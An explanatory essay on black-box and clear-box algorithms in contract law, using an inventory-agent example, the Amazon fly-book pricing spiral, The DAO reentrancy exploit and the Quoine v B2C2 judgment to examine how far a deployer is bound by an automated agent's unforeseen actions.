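# Black-box and clear-box algorithms, and the gap between what a user intends and what an automated agent does

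## What clear-box and black-box mean, and how an agent departs from what its user wanted

An automated agent is software that carries out a task for a person or company without anyone approving each step. It may buy goods, answer customers or delete files. Retailers have long used simple agents that reorder stock or change prices by a fixed rule, and trading firms use faster, more complicated ones to buy and sell securities. More recent agents run on large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to written instructions. Such a model can shop if it has access to a browser and a payment card. The Model Law on Automated Contracting from the United Nations trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), covers all of these with one definition, a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person".

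The deployer is the person or company that uses an agent for their own purposes (contract scholars often say "user"). The developer is whoever built the agent or the model inside it, if that is someone other than the deployer. The counterparty is the person or company on the other side of a deal.

An agent does not always do what its deployer wanted. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the errant tool problem. In one of their examples, a shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Someone has to bear the loss, and the seller can argue with some justice that the order should stand. Legal writers ask whether it should matter that nobody could have foreseen the result, and in particular that nobody could read the agent's decision logic. They call an agent "clear-box" if people can follow its logic and "black-box" if they cannot.

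### Scholz's classification

The contract-law version of the distinction comes from Lauren Henry Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017), which is about contracts in which an algorithm, not a person, determined some of the terms. Scholz sorts these contracts first by the algorithm's role, then by its task, and then by whether people can read the algorithm.

An algorithm can serve as either a mere tool or an artificial agent. It is a mere tool if nobody has delegated to it decisions that change someone's legal relationships. For example, a buyer who works out a bid on a calculator still makes the bid. With an artificial agent, a person sets an objective and some limits, and the program processes details that the person never looks at. Scholz finds an early sign of this distinction in a 1992 US federal case over a freedom-of-information request. The court held that a formula for rating the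 safety of motor carriers was more than a tool because it weighed the factors and set the rating directly.

An artificial agent's task is either to fill a gap or to negotiate. In a gap-filling contract, the parties agree that an algorithm will supply some term. Scholz, in *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, gives the example of a purchase on Amazon, where the standard conditions are the same for every buyer and an algorithm sets the price. Contract law has long handled similar agreements, such as one to pay the market price on a given date. A negotiating algorithm chooses which terms to offer or accept, or which company to deal with, as trading programs do when they buy and sell securities in milliseconds. The legal difference is considerable, because a negotiating algorithm can determine whether there is a deal at all, rather than just one term of a deal that people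 have already made.

Scholz divides algorithms that negotiate contracts into clear-box and black-box. An algorithm is clear-box when people can decipher its inner components or logic, and black-box when its logic is "functionally opaque". Trading programs can be either. She argues that a company using a black-box negotiator has not clearly consented to the particular contracts the algorithm makes, and proposes to solve this problem by treating the algorithm as the company's agent. Clear-box negotiators, she says, present no obstacle to a contract "if their behavior is foreseeable and limited in scope".

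Scholz defines clear-box and black-box algorithms by whether people can read their logic, but she also ties the terms to prediction. She writes that companies can anticipate what clear-box algorithms will do, and that black-box algorithms by definition show emergent behaviour, which the developer did not and could not predict. Her example is a stock-picking program for which a bank analyst sets the goals but cannot say beforehand which stocks it will pick. The same is true of a one-line rule that anyone can read, such as "buy the ten shares in the index with the lowest ratio of price to earnings", because nobody can say which ten shares it will buy next March. Being able to read an algorithm is different from being able to predict what it will do, and a good part of the confusion in this area comes from using one phrase for both.

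### Secrecy, legibility, determinism and predictability

People call a system a black box for at least four reasons: its owner keeps it secret, an expert could not follow it, it gives different answers to the same question, and nobody can say what it will do next.

Scholz cites *How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2015 paper by the information scholar Jenna Burrell that distinguishes three kinds of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open but the person looking at it cannot read code. The third arises from machine learning itself and from the scale at which developers have to apply it for it to be useful. A court can order a company to hand over secret code, and a shopkeeper who cannot read a program can hire someone who can, but neither step does much to explain a model with billions of numerical settings that no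 specialist can follow line by line.

Whether an algorithm is opaque also depends on who is looking at it. In the trading that Scholz describes, the firm on the other side sees a price or a refusal but not the program behind it, so even the simplest rule is a black box to that firm. When the question is what the deployer could have known, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a black-box algorithm is one whose logic people cannot in practice follow before it runs, even with full access and expert help.

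Determinism is distinct from legibility and predictability. An agent's action can be written as a = f(x, r), where x is everything the agent takes in (stock levels, prices, the text of a message), r is a random draw, and f is the procedure that turns them into an action. The agent is deterministic if r plays no part, so that the same x always gives the same a. It is legible if an expert can read f and follow it. It is predictable if somebody can state a in advance, which requires a usable grasp of f, advance knowledge of x, and, if r affects the action, luck.

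The guide that UNCITRAL publishes with its Model Law conflates two of these. It correctly explains "deterministic" as always producing the same output from the same input, but misleadingly adds that such a system may also be called "rule-based". A trained neural network (a large set of numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit examples) is deterministic as long as the weights stay fixed and nobody adds a random step, yet no one wrote its rule and possibly no one can read it. The instruction "pick a supplier from this list at random" is a simple written rule, but it is non-deterministic. Language models usually choose among likely next words partly by chance. Removing that randomness makes the output largely repeatable, but no easier to predict the first time.

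Predictability also comes in degrees. The guide describes a non-deterministic system as one whose output people may be unable to predict in a particular case, though it falls within a range of probabilities. Similarly, an insurer can't predict which houses will burn but can estimate how many will. Legal foreseeability doesn't require exact prediction either. A result is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the party's position could have expected it, or a result of that kind. An order that a deployer failed to predict may therefore still have been foreseeable, because the deployer had good reason to expect orders like it.

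Scholz describes black-box procedures as ones that people cannot functionally understand before the program runs and often cannot understand afterwards either. The word "often" means the definition also covers a system that nobody could have anticipated but an investigator can explain once the records are available. That explanation may help decide who pays or help the deployer fix the system, but it does not show that anyone could have prevented the result.

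### Two agents that reorder stock

Suppose a shop sells one product and its owner wants a program to reorder it. One agent follows a written rule: order 100 units when stock falls below 20 and the price is at most $50. The owner can say in advance whether the agent will order at any given stock level and price. She also knows that no single order can cost more than $5,000, before delivery and tax. She cannot predict the date of an order, because she does not know when stock will run down or what the supplier will charge that day. Afterwards, the log shows that the agent spent $4,800 when stock was at 19 and the price was $48. The rule fully explains this order, since both conditions held, and at $51 the agent would have bought nothing.

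The other agent has no written rule. Its developer trains it on two years of the shop's records to keep stock costs low, with cost defined as

C = pq + hI + sL

where q is the number of units bought at price p, I is the number in storage at a cost of h each, and L is the number of sales lost to an empty shelf, each carrying a charge of s. Training produces a neural network that takes in ten facts, among them stock, price, the day of the week and recent sales, and gives an order quantity.

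Before this agent runs, the owner knows its goal and the records used to train it. She can check how it would have done on past months that the developer held back, and she can give it invented situations and look at its answers. But she cannot test every combination of inputs. Ten inputs with only twenty possible values each make about ten trillion combinations, and no short statement of the agent's rule exists that would let her work out its answers to the ones she has not tried.

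Then one Tuesday, with 60 units on the shelf and the price at $58, the agent orders 340 units for $19,720. If the developer has kept the inputs and the weights, the owner can rerun the decision and get 340 again, since the agent is deterministic. She can also change one input at a time. If the order drops to 120 at a price of $49, for example, she learns that the high price pushed the quantity up. That may be enough to find a fault, but she still won't know whether the agent had learned a sound pattern (prices rise before shortages) or a coincidence in two years of records, and she can predict little about next Tuesday's order.

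### Where the gap comes from

An agent can follow the written rule and still order more than the owner wanted. Suppose it checks stock every morning and delivery takes four days. On Monday stock is at 19 and the agent orders 100 units. Nothing arrives on Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, so stock stays below 20 and the agent orders 100 more each day. By Friday the shop has bought 400 units for $19,200. The owner's rule doesn't count goods already on their way, an omission that a programmer with experience of stock systems would probably have spotted quickly.

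Omissions of this kind also affect trained agents when the developer leaves something out of the goal. If the developer forgets the charge for lost sales, so that s is zero, the cheapest policy is to buy nothing, and training will push the agent towards keeping the shop empty. Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists know this problem as an incomplete objective, and agency lawyers know it as instructions that do not cover everything a person acting for someone else will face. In a complicated setting nobody can list every acceptable act and every limit, so some omission is close to certain.

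An agent can also depart from what its user wanted when it meets conditions nobody planned for, though the line between these cases and simple omissions is blurred. Suppose a safety recall cuts the supplier's price from $48 to $6. The written rule has a price ceiling but no floor, so when stock reaches 19 the agent buys 100 units that the shop may not be allowed to sell. The missing floor is also an omission, but it is harder to foresee. Late deliveries happen every week, so the owner could have found the flaw they expose by thinking through an ordinary Monday, whereas a recall of this product may never have occurred to anyone. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with the implied instruction to buy groceries at the best cost shops for eggs just after an outbreak of bird flu. The right purchase is then no longer obvious, even to a person.

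The agent could have ordered 340 units even if the goal was complete and the trading day normal. Training selected a procedure because it did well on past records, and nobody chose what that procedure would do in situations the records barely covered. If high prices in those two years mostly came just before holiday shortages, the agent may have learned to buy heavily when the price rises, and this time the price rose because the supplier had raised its fees. This gap is particular to black-box agents because it comes from a learned decision rule that no one wrote. Omissions from the goal and unplanned conditions can affect clear-box agents too, and with a trained agent it can be hard to tell afterwards which of the three causes was responsible.

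The owner can easily protect herself against some of this by putting written limits on the trained agent, so that it places at most one order a week, for no more than 100 units at no more than $50 each. Its choices within those limits remain as opaque as before, but she now knows the most she can lose in a week, which the owner with the unguarded written rule did not. Scholz writes that deploying a clear-box negotiator may show intent to be bound to "a reasonably firm universe of outcomes". A black-box agent with these limits also meets that description. If that is what matters, the limits on an agent may deserve more of a court's attention than whether its logic can be read.

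### The contract and agency law involved

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, and courts judge both by objective intent, which is what a reasonable observer would think a party meant from its words and conduct, whatever it privately thought. A supplier who receives an order for 340 units from the shop's account sees an ordinary order, even if it astonishes the owner. Scholz adds that the intent must be to enter a contract with particular terms, and that a general wish to do business is not enough. This requirement is awkward to apply to trained agents.

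Some scholars doubt that there is any relevant intent at all. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, cite James Toomey's argument that AI agents can no more intend a contract than a cloud that happens to form words intends a message. The comparison works against the idea that the software itself agrees to anything, but less well against the idea that the deployer does, because someone sent the agent, unlike the cloud. UNCITRAL likewise calls automated systems tools with no independent will. Scholz rejects the "mere tool" view, but her position is closer to UNCITRAL's than the wording suggests. She does not think algorithms are persons either, but argues that people have given them a job that a calculator never had.

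The law of agency deals with people, called agents, who act for other people, called principals. Under the definition that Riedl and Desai quote from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, the relationship arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Software cannot consent, so an automated agent is not an agent in this legal sense.

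An agent's power to commit the principal depends on authority. Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, either expressly or by implication. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. Because the principal doesn't name a carrier, the agent has implied authority to make a reasonable choice, and may pick a $95 service over a $75 one that seems less reliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded actual authority and may have to pay the extra $50. The risk of having to pay helps keep human agents within their instructions, but it doesn't deter a program that has no money of its own.

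Apparent authority, which some courts call ostensible authority, protects the counterparty. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it exists when the principal's words or conduct represent to a third party that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on that. If a shop has let a clerk place orders with the same supplier for years, it cannot escape the latest order by producing a private memo that capped the clerk's spending, if the supplier had no reason to know of the memo. Principals who want to get out of a deal usually argue either that the agent was never their agent or that the agent exceeded its authority.

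A principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards. This is called ratification, and Scholz describes it as accepting the benefits of the agent's act. If a clerk orders 340 units without permission and the owner, knowing this, sells them, the order binds her as if she had approved it at the start.

Attribution treats an agent's action as the action of a particular person or company, while liability is the legal duty to bear a loss or a penalty. UNCITRAL's scheme attributes an output to the person behind it, never to the system, and this is ordinarily a preliminary step before a court applies liability rules from other law. In England those rules come from old, general bodies of law. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that an expert taskforce considered contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation, and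 concluded that they can largely deal with harm from AI. So even if the order for 340 units is indisputably the shop's, the owner may still have a defence of mistake against the supplier, or a claim against the developer who trained the agent.

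## Two booksellers' pricing programs and The DAO: readable rules with unforeseen results

Someone who can read a rule still needs to know its inputs to predict what it will do, and those inputs sometimes come from another program. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology, while used copies started at $35.54. Each seller apparently had a program that set its price by applying a one-line rule to the other seller's price, and neither had chosen to ask so much.

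### How the booksellers' prices rose

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his lab tried to buy a spare copy and found the cheaper of the two new ones at $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by that evening one had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen tracked the two prices and found a pattern that held for the next week. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

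If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is B, profnath moves to 0.9983B, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983B ≈ 1.2684B

Each round raises the price by almost 27%, so after n rounds it is 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. A price of $100 reaches about $1,080 after ten rounds, passes a million dollars in the 39th and stands at about $23.4 million after the 52nd, which takes less than eight weeks at one round a day. The $100 is an assumption, since Eisen did not see where the prices began, but the figures he recorded fit the formula closely. On the day the lab noticed the listing, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Applying the formula for ten more rounds gives a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he saw on 18 April.

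The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was more than 1. As long as profnath undercut by only 0.17%, almost any smaller markup by the other seller would also have raised prices, but more slowly. If profnath had undercut by 22%, both prices would have fallen towards zero.

Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's aim is harder to guess, because a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should rarely sell anything. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had a long record of good feedback and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted. It would then buy profnath's copy and send it to the buyer, and the 27% markup would cover the cost and leave a profit. Both aims are sensible, and both rules are harmless against a rival with a fixed price.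 If the rival charged $100, profnath would settle at $99.83, or bordeebook at $127.06.

Neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check" on its prices. A ceiling in either one would have stopped the rise. If profnath's price had been capped at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12. Somebody eventually noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, which is again 1.270589 times as much.

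Neither seller could have found the price spiral in its own code, because the spiral also depended on the other seller's program. But Eisen worked out both rules from the public prices alone, and could then predict the next price to five significant figures. He also learned that automatic pricing was increasingly common among Amazon's retailers and that several companies sold it as a service. In such a market, a seller who ties its price to a rival's has reason to expect that the rival may be doing the same. So the sellers could probably have foreseen that a spiral like this might happen, even though neither foresaw this one.

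Eisen mentions no buyer, so nobody had to take responsibility for the price. If a third program had bought the book, a court might have had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other, as the Singapore courts later did in *Quoine v B2C2*.

Such loops are harder to untangle when they involve more participants. Scholz opens her article with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% amid automated trading. She attributes the lasting uncertainty about its cause partly to the secrecy of many of the programs involved. But in the case she treats as the clearest example of a black box, anyone could read the code.

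### The DAO and the flaw in its code

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund without managers. It ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared record, called a blockchain, of payments in a currency called ether. The network also runs programs stored on the blockchain, known as smart contracts, which can hold ether and pay it out according to rules in their code. Investors sent ether to The DAO's program in return for tokens, which let them vote on which projects to fund and share in any returns. A company called Slock.it had written the software and published the code. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016 (Morris 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*), and on 17 June someone began emptying it.

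The attacker used the procedure for leaving the fund. An investor could not simply withdraw money, but could "split" from The DAO by moving a share of its ether into a new fund, called a child DAO, and waiting there for about four weeks. The split function did three things in order:

1. It moved the investor's share of the ether into the child fund.
2. It paid the investor any reward that was due.
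3. It set the investor's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, a payment can go to a program and start it running. The attacker wrote a program that responded to the reward payment by requesting the split again. The function had not yet reached its third step, so the balance still showed the full amount. The DAO therefore moved the same share a second time and paid another reward, which triggered another request.

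Programmers call this reentrancy, because a function starts again before its first run has finished. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, compares it to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. With a share of 100 ether, twenty nested requests would move 2,000 ether before the balance went to zero. The attacker got around that limit by moving the tokens to a second account before the third step ran, then moving them back and starting again. Setting the balance to zero before sending the money would have prevented the attack.

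The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Scholz puts the loss at $50 million, WithSecure (2016), a security company, at $53 million, and Morris at more than $60 million. Most of the difference probably comes from the exchange rate. Ether fell from over $21 to about $13 as the news spread, which reduced the value of 3.6 million ether from some $76 million to $47 million.

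This flaw was much better known than the booksellers' loop. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, recalls that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned of reentrant contracts in August 2014. In May 2016 Sirer and two others published *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO*, which pointed out that a bug in a smart contract may leave money irrecoverable and that nobody can easily update the program. In June a programmer publicly described the reentrancy problem in other contracts, and a member of The DAO's forum confirmed that The DAO's reward payments had it too. Three days before the attack, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that Slock.it had prepared a fix and that its founder had said no funds were at risk. The fix still needed the agreement of The DAO's 23,000 voting members.

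Even that fix would not have been enough, because it corrected the order of steps only inside the function that paid rewards. The split function called that function and still reset the balance last. A reviewer who checked the functions one at a time could easily have judged the repaired reward function safe and missed what happened when the split function called it. The booksellers' rules had the same weakness, but one developer had written both of The DAO's functions and could have tested them together.

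### Whether the code's result should stand

The next day an open letter appeared from someone claiming to be the attacker. The writer said they had studied the code, found a "feature where splitting is rewarded with additional ether", and "rightfully claimed" 3,641,694 ether. The claim had some basis. Morris quotes The DAO's own website, which told investors that no explanation or other document could add obligations or guarantees "beyond those set forth in the DAO's code". If the code was the whole agreement and it allowed the withdrawal, it is not obvious which term the attacker had broken.

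Sirer, a critic of The DAO, partly agreed. In *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), written for Hacking Distributed on the day of the attack, he doubted that "hack" was the right word. He argued that people need a specification of what a program should do before they can call something a bug, and that The DAO had none apart from its code. He added that if the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it without qualms.

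In *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum, argued that any theft from a smart contract is by definition a difference between implementation and intent. If the users had intended the transfer, it would have been a donation. But he didn't think better specifications could remove the difference altogether, because people cannot fully state what they want. For instance, a rule that nobody may take 10,000 ether from a fund has to allow for a payment that the members approved in return for a useful service, and also for the possibility that somebody tricked them into approving it.

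Sirer's argument is strong against anyone who says both that the code was the only evidence of what the investors meant and that the code was wrong. But I would not need a separate specification here.

The third step of the split function sets the investor's balance to zero, which makes sense only if each investor was meant to withdraw a share only once. A reasonable observer could see that purpose in the code. The website's terms gave the code priority over other documents, but they did not settle how to interpret it. No court ruled on that question, and when Scholz searched US case law in May 2017, she found no decision that mentioned decentralized autonomous organizations.

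Ethereum's users settled the matter themselves. They had time because the waiting period kept the attacker from taking the ether out of the child fund for about 27 days. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, proposed a change to the network's software that would freeze the ether without reversing any transaction. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used their own hacks to move some of the money to safety, Fortune (2016) reported.

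The network finally adopted a "hard fork", a change of rules that splits the record in two if some computers refuse it. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, was uneasy about it. Five days before the fork, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "No decision is the right one". On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract that paid investors one ether for every 100 tokens. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners, the operators whose computers add new entries to the record, accepted the change.

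The people who refused kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic and published a declaration of independence. "Code is law", they wrote, and nobody may reverse a transaction for any reason. They conceded that rescuing the investors had "felt right" at first glance, but objected that if a majority can undo one transaction on moral grounds, it can undo any other, and people around the world disagree about morals. That is a serious problem for a system whose selling point was that no one could interfere with it, though the investors had not agreed to lose their money to a misplaced line of code.

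So the attacker kept the gains on only one of the two records. Most users and developers chose the record with the refund, and Sirer puts the current market value of the other, Ethereum Classic, at far less than 1% of Ethereum's. Some owners never claimed their rescued money. DL News reports that about 75,000 unclaimed ether, now worth more than $220 million, will pay for work on Ethereum's security.

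### Was The DAO a black box?

Scholz calls decentralized autonomous organizations "the clearest example of black box algorithmic contracts". She argues that the contracts an organization's program makes are unenforceable under ordinary contract law because the investors' intent is too far removed from them, but she would bind the investors by treating the program as their agent.

The DAO fits Scholz's definition of a black-box algorithm badly. Its code was public and people could decipher its logic, which is her test for a clear box. It was also deterministic, as any program on Ethereum has to be, because thousands of computers run it separately and must all get the same result. Scholz also writes of "self-teaching" algorithms, but The DAO learned nothing from data, and its members chose investments by voting. The attack was not emergent in her sense either, since other programmers had described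 this type of flaw and Slock.it was already working on a fix for part of it. The distance she sees between the investors and the fund's contracts is real, but it comes from delegation, and a shareholder in an ordinary company is about as far from the contracts its managers sign.

Her phrase "functionally opaque" allows a better defence of the classification. Probably few of the 23,000 members read the code, and fewer still would have understood it. Sirer notes that even the designer of Solidity, the language in which Slock.it wrote The DAO, had reviewed the code, and the flaw still got through. Sirer partly blames the language, in which a line that looks like a simple payment can set off another program, so that code does not run "plainly, as read". On this view, publishing the code did not give investors a usable understanding of what the rules would do.

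*Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2022) describes a study in which developers reviewed a contract with two security flaws, one of them reentrancy. Six years after the attack on The DAO had made reentrancy notorious, thirteen participants found neither flaw and eight found both. Six of those eight had formal training in smart contracts, while ten of the thirteen who found nothing relied on informal sources such as YouTube. Training seems to help, although the group is too small to show by how much.

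Understanding The DAO's code took skill and attention, and an investor could in principle have hired an expert to read it. Expert help would be much less useful with a trained neural network. If the standard is whether someone with full access and expert help could understand the program, The DAO was a clear box, although almost everyone failed to read it properly. A broader definition, which counts a program as a black box whenever the people relying on it do not understand it, would also cover most insurance policies, and courts routinely hold people to those.

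The protections that mattered most worked whether or not anyone had read the code. Buterin credits the four-week lock on child funds with greatly limiting the damage, because it left time to respond. The DAO had held about $150 million, and on the day of the attack he also advised developers to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million until they had more experience and better tools.

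## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

On the night of 19 April 2017, a program belonging to B2C2, an English trading firm, sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate on an exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. Quoine cancelled the sale the next day. Unlike The DAO attack and the $23 million listing for a book about flies, this dispute went to court. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, first in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) and then, by four judges to one, in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). To decide the case, the judges had to work out what a company knows when its program makes a contract and nobody is watching.

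### How the trades happened

Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. It estimated that it made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the alert that should have reported the failure was off.

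Over the next six days the existing orders ran down. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software kept estimating the cost of buying it back at the prices on offer. Late on 19 April, so few sell orders remained that the estimate jumped, and the customers' collateral no longer covered their loans. The software then bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, with no limit on that price, as Quoine had designed it to do.

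The Singapore International Commercial Court traced the purchases one by one. Pulsar's first purchases cost between 0.039 and 0.043 bitcoin per ether, close to the market rate. When the sell orders at those prices ran out, the software bought at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 p.m. the cheapest sell orders left were B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth roughly 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the software didn't check the balance and left Pulsar with an enormous negative one.

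### Where the price of ten bitcoin came from

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading software. The program's first stage calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignoring very small ones, and later stages adjusted that price. If there were no usable orders, the program would stop. Boonen wanted it to run unattended, so he had it always add made-up orders at a fixed "deep price" to the ones it read. These affected the price only when real orders ran short.

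For sales of ether, the deep price was at first close to infinity and later about 50 bitcoin. Boonen cut it to 10 in June 2016, when he gave each pair of currencies its own figure. He testified that 50 was too high to be a useful safeguard, and that he did not want exchanges to reject the orders. He also said the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

Quoine argued that the deep prices were a trap for other people's errors. Its expert witness pointed out that they produced sell orders but no buy orders, because a minimum-size rule blocked those, and that nothing capped the amount of bitcoin the program could receive for its ether. The trial judge nevertheless believed Boonen. He found that the deep price was mainly there to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in a market with few orders, that Boonen had thought a sale at that price possible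 but unlikely, and that the choice was "opportunistic" but not "sinister".

B2C2's program was a clear box. Experts for both sides read the code and agreed on how it set its prices. They could trace the figure of 10 bitcoin to a decision that a particular person made in a particular month, but they could not tell from the code why he made it.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". By then B2C2's program had started to resell the bitcoin, and it sold almost a third on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

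### Why a mistake needs someone's knowledge

Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website, which said Quoine might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that it could not add a term to the contract by uploading a document without telling users. Some other exchanges had an express right to cancel clearly erroneous trades. Quoine adopted one in September 2017, five months after the disputed trades.

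That left the defence of unilateral mistake, which applies when one party is wrong about a fundamental term of a contract and the other party knows it. In Singapore's leading case, customers ordered printers from a website at a price that someone had entered by mistake. They knew the price was too good to be true, and the courts did not hold the seller to it.

The requirement that the other party knew of the mistake follows from the rule of objective intent. A shop that lists a printer at the wrong price appears to offer it at that price. A buyer with no reason for suspicion can rely on that offer, but one who knows the shop doesn't mean it can't. If courts dropped the knowledge requirement, anybody who regretted a deal could try to escape it by claiming a private misunderstanding.

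Singapore has two versions of the rule. Under the common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. Actual knowledge includes deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious. A court can also grant relief under equity, a more flexible body of rules that judges developed alongside the common law, when the other party had only constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable person in its position would have known. But the mistaken party must then also show that the other party acted unconscionably, and the contract is only voidable, so it stands unless the mistaken party has it set aside.

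The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, at least under the common law. The classic example is an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats, thinking they were old. If he merely believed the oats were old, he had to take them, even if the farmer knew he believed this. He could refuse only if the farmer knew that he thought the contract itself promised old oats.

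### The majority's method

The Singapore Court of Appeal first considered whether there were contracts at all, since nobody at either company knew of the trades until afterwards. It relied on an English case in which software issued insurance policies on terms that insurers had approved in advance. Those policies bound an insurer that did not yet know they existed. In the same way, B2C2 and the two customers made a contract when one program accepted the other's offer.

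Pulsar's co-founder testified that the firm had never contemplated trades so far from the market price. The trial judge accepted this as a mistake fundamental to the contracts, but the majority on appeal did not. The order placed for Pulsar was to buy at the best available price, and the software did that. Pulsar wrongly assumed that the exchange would keep working properly, which is closer to the trainer's belief about the oats than to a misunderstanding of the terms.

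That finding was probably enough to defeat the common-law defence. But the majority left open whether equity covers wider kinds of mistake, so it assumed there was a relevant mistake and examined B2C2's knowledge. The best-known part of the judgment rests on that assumption.

Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the deal, knowing the facts, and argued that no sane buyer would then have agreed to 10 bitcoin. Both courts rejected this as artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had given up the chance to look at each deal first. The courts instead considered the programmer's knowledge. A deterministic program does only what its programmer set it to do, so the majority thought a court could work backwards from the program's output to the state of mind of the person responsible for it.

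The two courts differed over when the programmer's knowledge counts. The Singapore International Commercial Court looked at what he knew when he wrote the relevant part of the program, which for the deep price meant June 2016. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik objected that a programmer can't know of a future mistake. The majority in the Court of Appeal replied that he need only foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one. It also counted knowledge gained up to the moment of the contract, and included the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm".

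*Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, by the law firm WongPartnership, describes this as deviating "somewhat" from the trial decision, but the difference would decide some cases. Suppose Boonen had noticed on 16 April that orders were disappearing, guessed that Quoine's pricing had failed, and left his program running in the hope of a windfall. B2C2 would be safe if only his thoughts in June 2016 counted, but not under the majority's rule. There was no evidence that he had noticed anything. B2C2 traded on 15 exchanges, and Quoine's market in ether and bitcoin was small.

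The majority asked whether the programmer set out to exploit a mistake, and knew or ought to have known that the offer would "only ever be accepted" by someone who was making one. Boonen did not fit this description. He expected a sale at 10 bitcoin only in some extraordinary event, and he realised that an error might be one cause but did not think it the only possible one. The majority said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm".

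Read literally, "only ever" is very hard to satisfy, since a programmer who expects 99 of every 100 acceptances to be mistakes could still point to the hundredth. But the majority also put the test more loosely, asking whether the programmer contemplated that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. This version is more sensible because it depends on the programmer's purpose, so it would catch someone who set out to exploit mistakes while admitting that an occasional buyer might accept willingly. Boonen passes that test too, but only because the trial judge believed his account of why he chose the number.

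### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court who sat on the appeal, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He accepted that the case did not fit the common-law rule, because it was hard to find a mistake about a term when both programs had followed their instructions. But he thought equity could deal with a mistake this fundamental even if it was not about a term.

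Lord Mance's main objection was that the majority's test left out the market conditions at the time of the trade. A human trader offered 250 times the going rate will look for an explanation and, if no news accounts for it, will realise that something has gone wrong. The majority instead considered what Boonen had in mind ten months before the trade, when he could not have known anything about that night. Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and thought that handing them the work should not remove from the inquiry the facts that usually decide it.

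Lord Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades were anything other than the result of a fundamental error. That was easy to answer here, because B2C2 itself had attributed the trades to such an error at 6.15 in the morning. Boonen had testified that the deep price was for occasions when "the unfathomable actually crystallises", but the trades resulted from a fault at Quoine rather than any such event in the market.

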